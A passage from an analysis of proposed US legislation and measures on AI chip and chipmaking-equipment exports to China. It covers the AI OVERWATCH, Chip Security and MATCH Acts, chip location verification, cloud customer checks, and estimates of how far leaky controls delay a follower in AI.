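Congress may soon change several of these rows through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to it: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on December 3. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as the first time Scott had signaled support. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it.

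### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would combine a threshold with something like a limit on quantity. It would ban sales of data-center chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries anywhere. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800. The lower figure would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under 21,000, as it designed the H800 and H20 to fit earlier limits. Nvidia could still design another chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory like the H20's. That chip would need a license but would not be banned.

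At least 30 days before approving any license, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not harm the American lead in "total nationally installed processing power capacity." This test is closer to what matters for training than a test of individual chips, because it considers total capacity. But it leaves out memory bandwidth, so a large sale of H20s could look harmless.

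The defense bill contains a different version, which would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to a July press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports won't reduce US supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorized parties remote access. Blanket approvals would not be possible. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block a license. If the ban expired without a replacement, the executive branch could again choose the ceiling.

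### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly than controls on chips, but they affect how much China can expand its chip supply in later years. The machines at issue print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Chinese factories expose the same layer several times, a method called multi-patterning, to print finer circuits than a single exposure allows. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, notes that China has imported hundreds of older DUV machines because Dutch and Japanese controls are looser than American ones.

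According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress Moves to Strip Commerce of Chip Export Discretion*, a bill before the U.S. Congress would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted. An amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. The Senate text also calls on allied governments to refuse licenses to service equipment at listed Chinese factories.

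Restricting servicing can limit China's use of machines that governments have already let it buy. A chip can run for years without help from Nvidia, but a lithography machine needs constant attention from its maker's engineers. FDD Action expects that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened the provision from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML get US permission to service restricted machines. The effect would then depend on how often the Bureau granted permission.

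The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls, though a waiver could allow more time. CNAS (2026) describes the allies' difficulty as a coordination problem, since no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. If an ally made too little progress, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a toolmaker that violated the rule could lose access to American technology, be fined or have assets seized.

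None of this would affect Chinese AI chip output much in 2027 if memory remains the tightest limit. The case for the bill concerns 2030, when the size of the American lead in Rhodium's scenarios depends mostly on how fast Chinese production has grown.

### Location checks

A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply, since nothing travels faster than light. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so if the reply comes back after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. A smuggler who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to copy its key to a device there.

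Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers. A more serious limit is that a location check can't show who is using a chip. Signed reports are also said to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, not the H100 or H200, and a well-funded adversary might be able to fake the reports.

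On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, but it gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all B200s, they would amount to about 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide through 2025.

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips shipped abroad, but the check need not be electronic. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the buyer's site are one of several options in the version a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that audits have to be random or at very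 short notice, or the company can move things before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and even a surprise visit might miss dummy servers of the kind that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case if inspectors only read the labels. A signed reply from each chip would be much harder to fake.

Location checks make detection more likely, but deterrence also depends on the consequences of being caught. At a resale price of five times cost, a fine of twice the goods' value would not deter a smuggler even if investigators caught every deal. An established cloud company has more to lose, because Nvidia could refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. The checks should therefore work better against diversion by established data center operators than by shell companies that expect to disappear after one sale.

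In August 2025 Nvidia argued against another idea, remote "kill switches" that could disable an exported chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's warning that such features give hackers a way in. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, although any software that reports to an outside server adds some risk.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

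In an identity check, the provider establishes who the customer is, who owns it and where its parent company is headquartered before renting out chips. The Commerce Department has proposed a general requirement for such checks, and narrower duties already exist. Under the November rule, operators are expected to investigate ownership, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and remote-access safeguards among the conditions for selling H200s to China.

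These checks would be most useful if someone combined the results. If a developer split its leases among 20 providers to stay under the November rule's threshold, each provider could identify the customer correctly without knowing about the other leases. If all 20 had to report large customers to the Bureau, officials could add up the leases, but they still would not know what the chips were being used for.

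### Objections and replies

Critics can name a way around each of these measures, and they are usually right. A buyer can rent chips to get around a ban on shipping, or use a middleman to get around an identity check. The usual reply is that several channels should be closed together. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, makes this case for the three bills on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorses them. The leakage formula supports the reply only if the closed channels include the one that responds most to price. In the invented market above, closing smuggling and Chinese production but leaving renting open would still give a leakage rate of 38%. The three bills would have the same gap without the rules on renting, so the remote-access language that Faisal reports in the AI OVERWATCH Act may matter more than the ban on Blackwells.

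Another objection is that lost sales weaken American companies. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants the defense bill to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The immediate harm to Nvidia looks small. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and it can sell its chips elsewhere while they are scarce. The objection would be much stronger if supply caught up with demand, because Nvidia could then no longer replace lost sales with other buyers.

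Nvidia has changed its position, at least in public. In 2025 it lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it trusted Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern "and in what quantities." At the December 3 hearing, Senator Banks reminded Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

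The burden on allies and honest customers is harder to dismiss. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He worries about "vilifying an entire region," but said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This suggests a reasonable trade in which operators that accept location checks get their licenses faster. ASML has less to gain. It expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and the MATCH Act would put part of that under the control of a foreign government. CNAS warns that allies may balk.

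Supporters of the controls argue that even a leaky restriction causes a useful delay. In the model of the lag between leader and follower, with effective compute growing ninefold a year, halving the follower's compute adds 3.8 months to the lag. With 40% leakage, the follower loses 30% of its compute instead of 50%, which cuts the added lag by about half, to just under two months. With 60% leakage, the added lag is a little over one month.

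The delay also does not accumulate. If the restriction keeps the follower's compute 30% lower than it would have been, the follower stays two months further behind, even if the ban lasts 18 months. When a new American model finds flaws in software, two months may be enough for companies to fix them before a Chinese model can exploit them. A two-month delay would make little difference to a weapons program that takes ten years.
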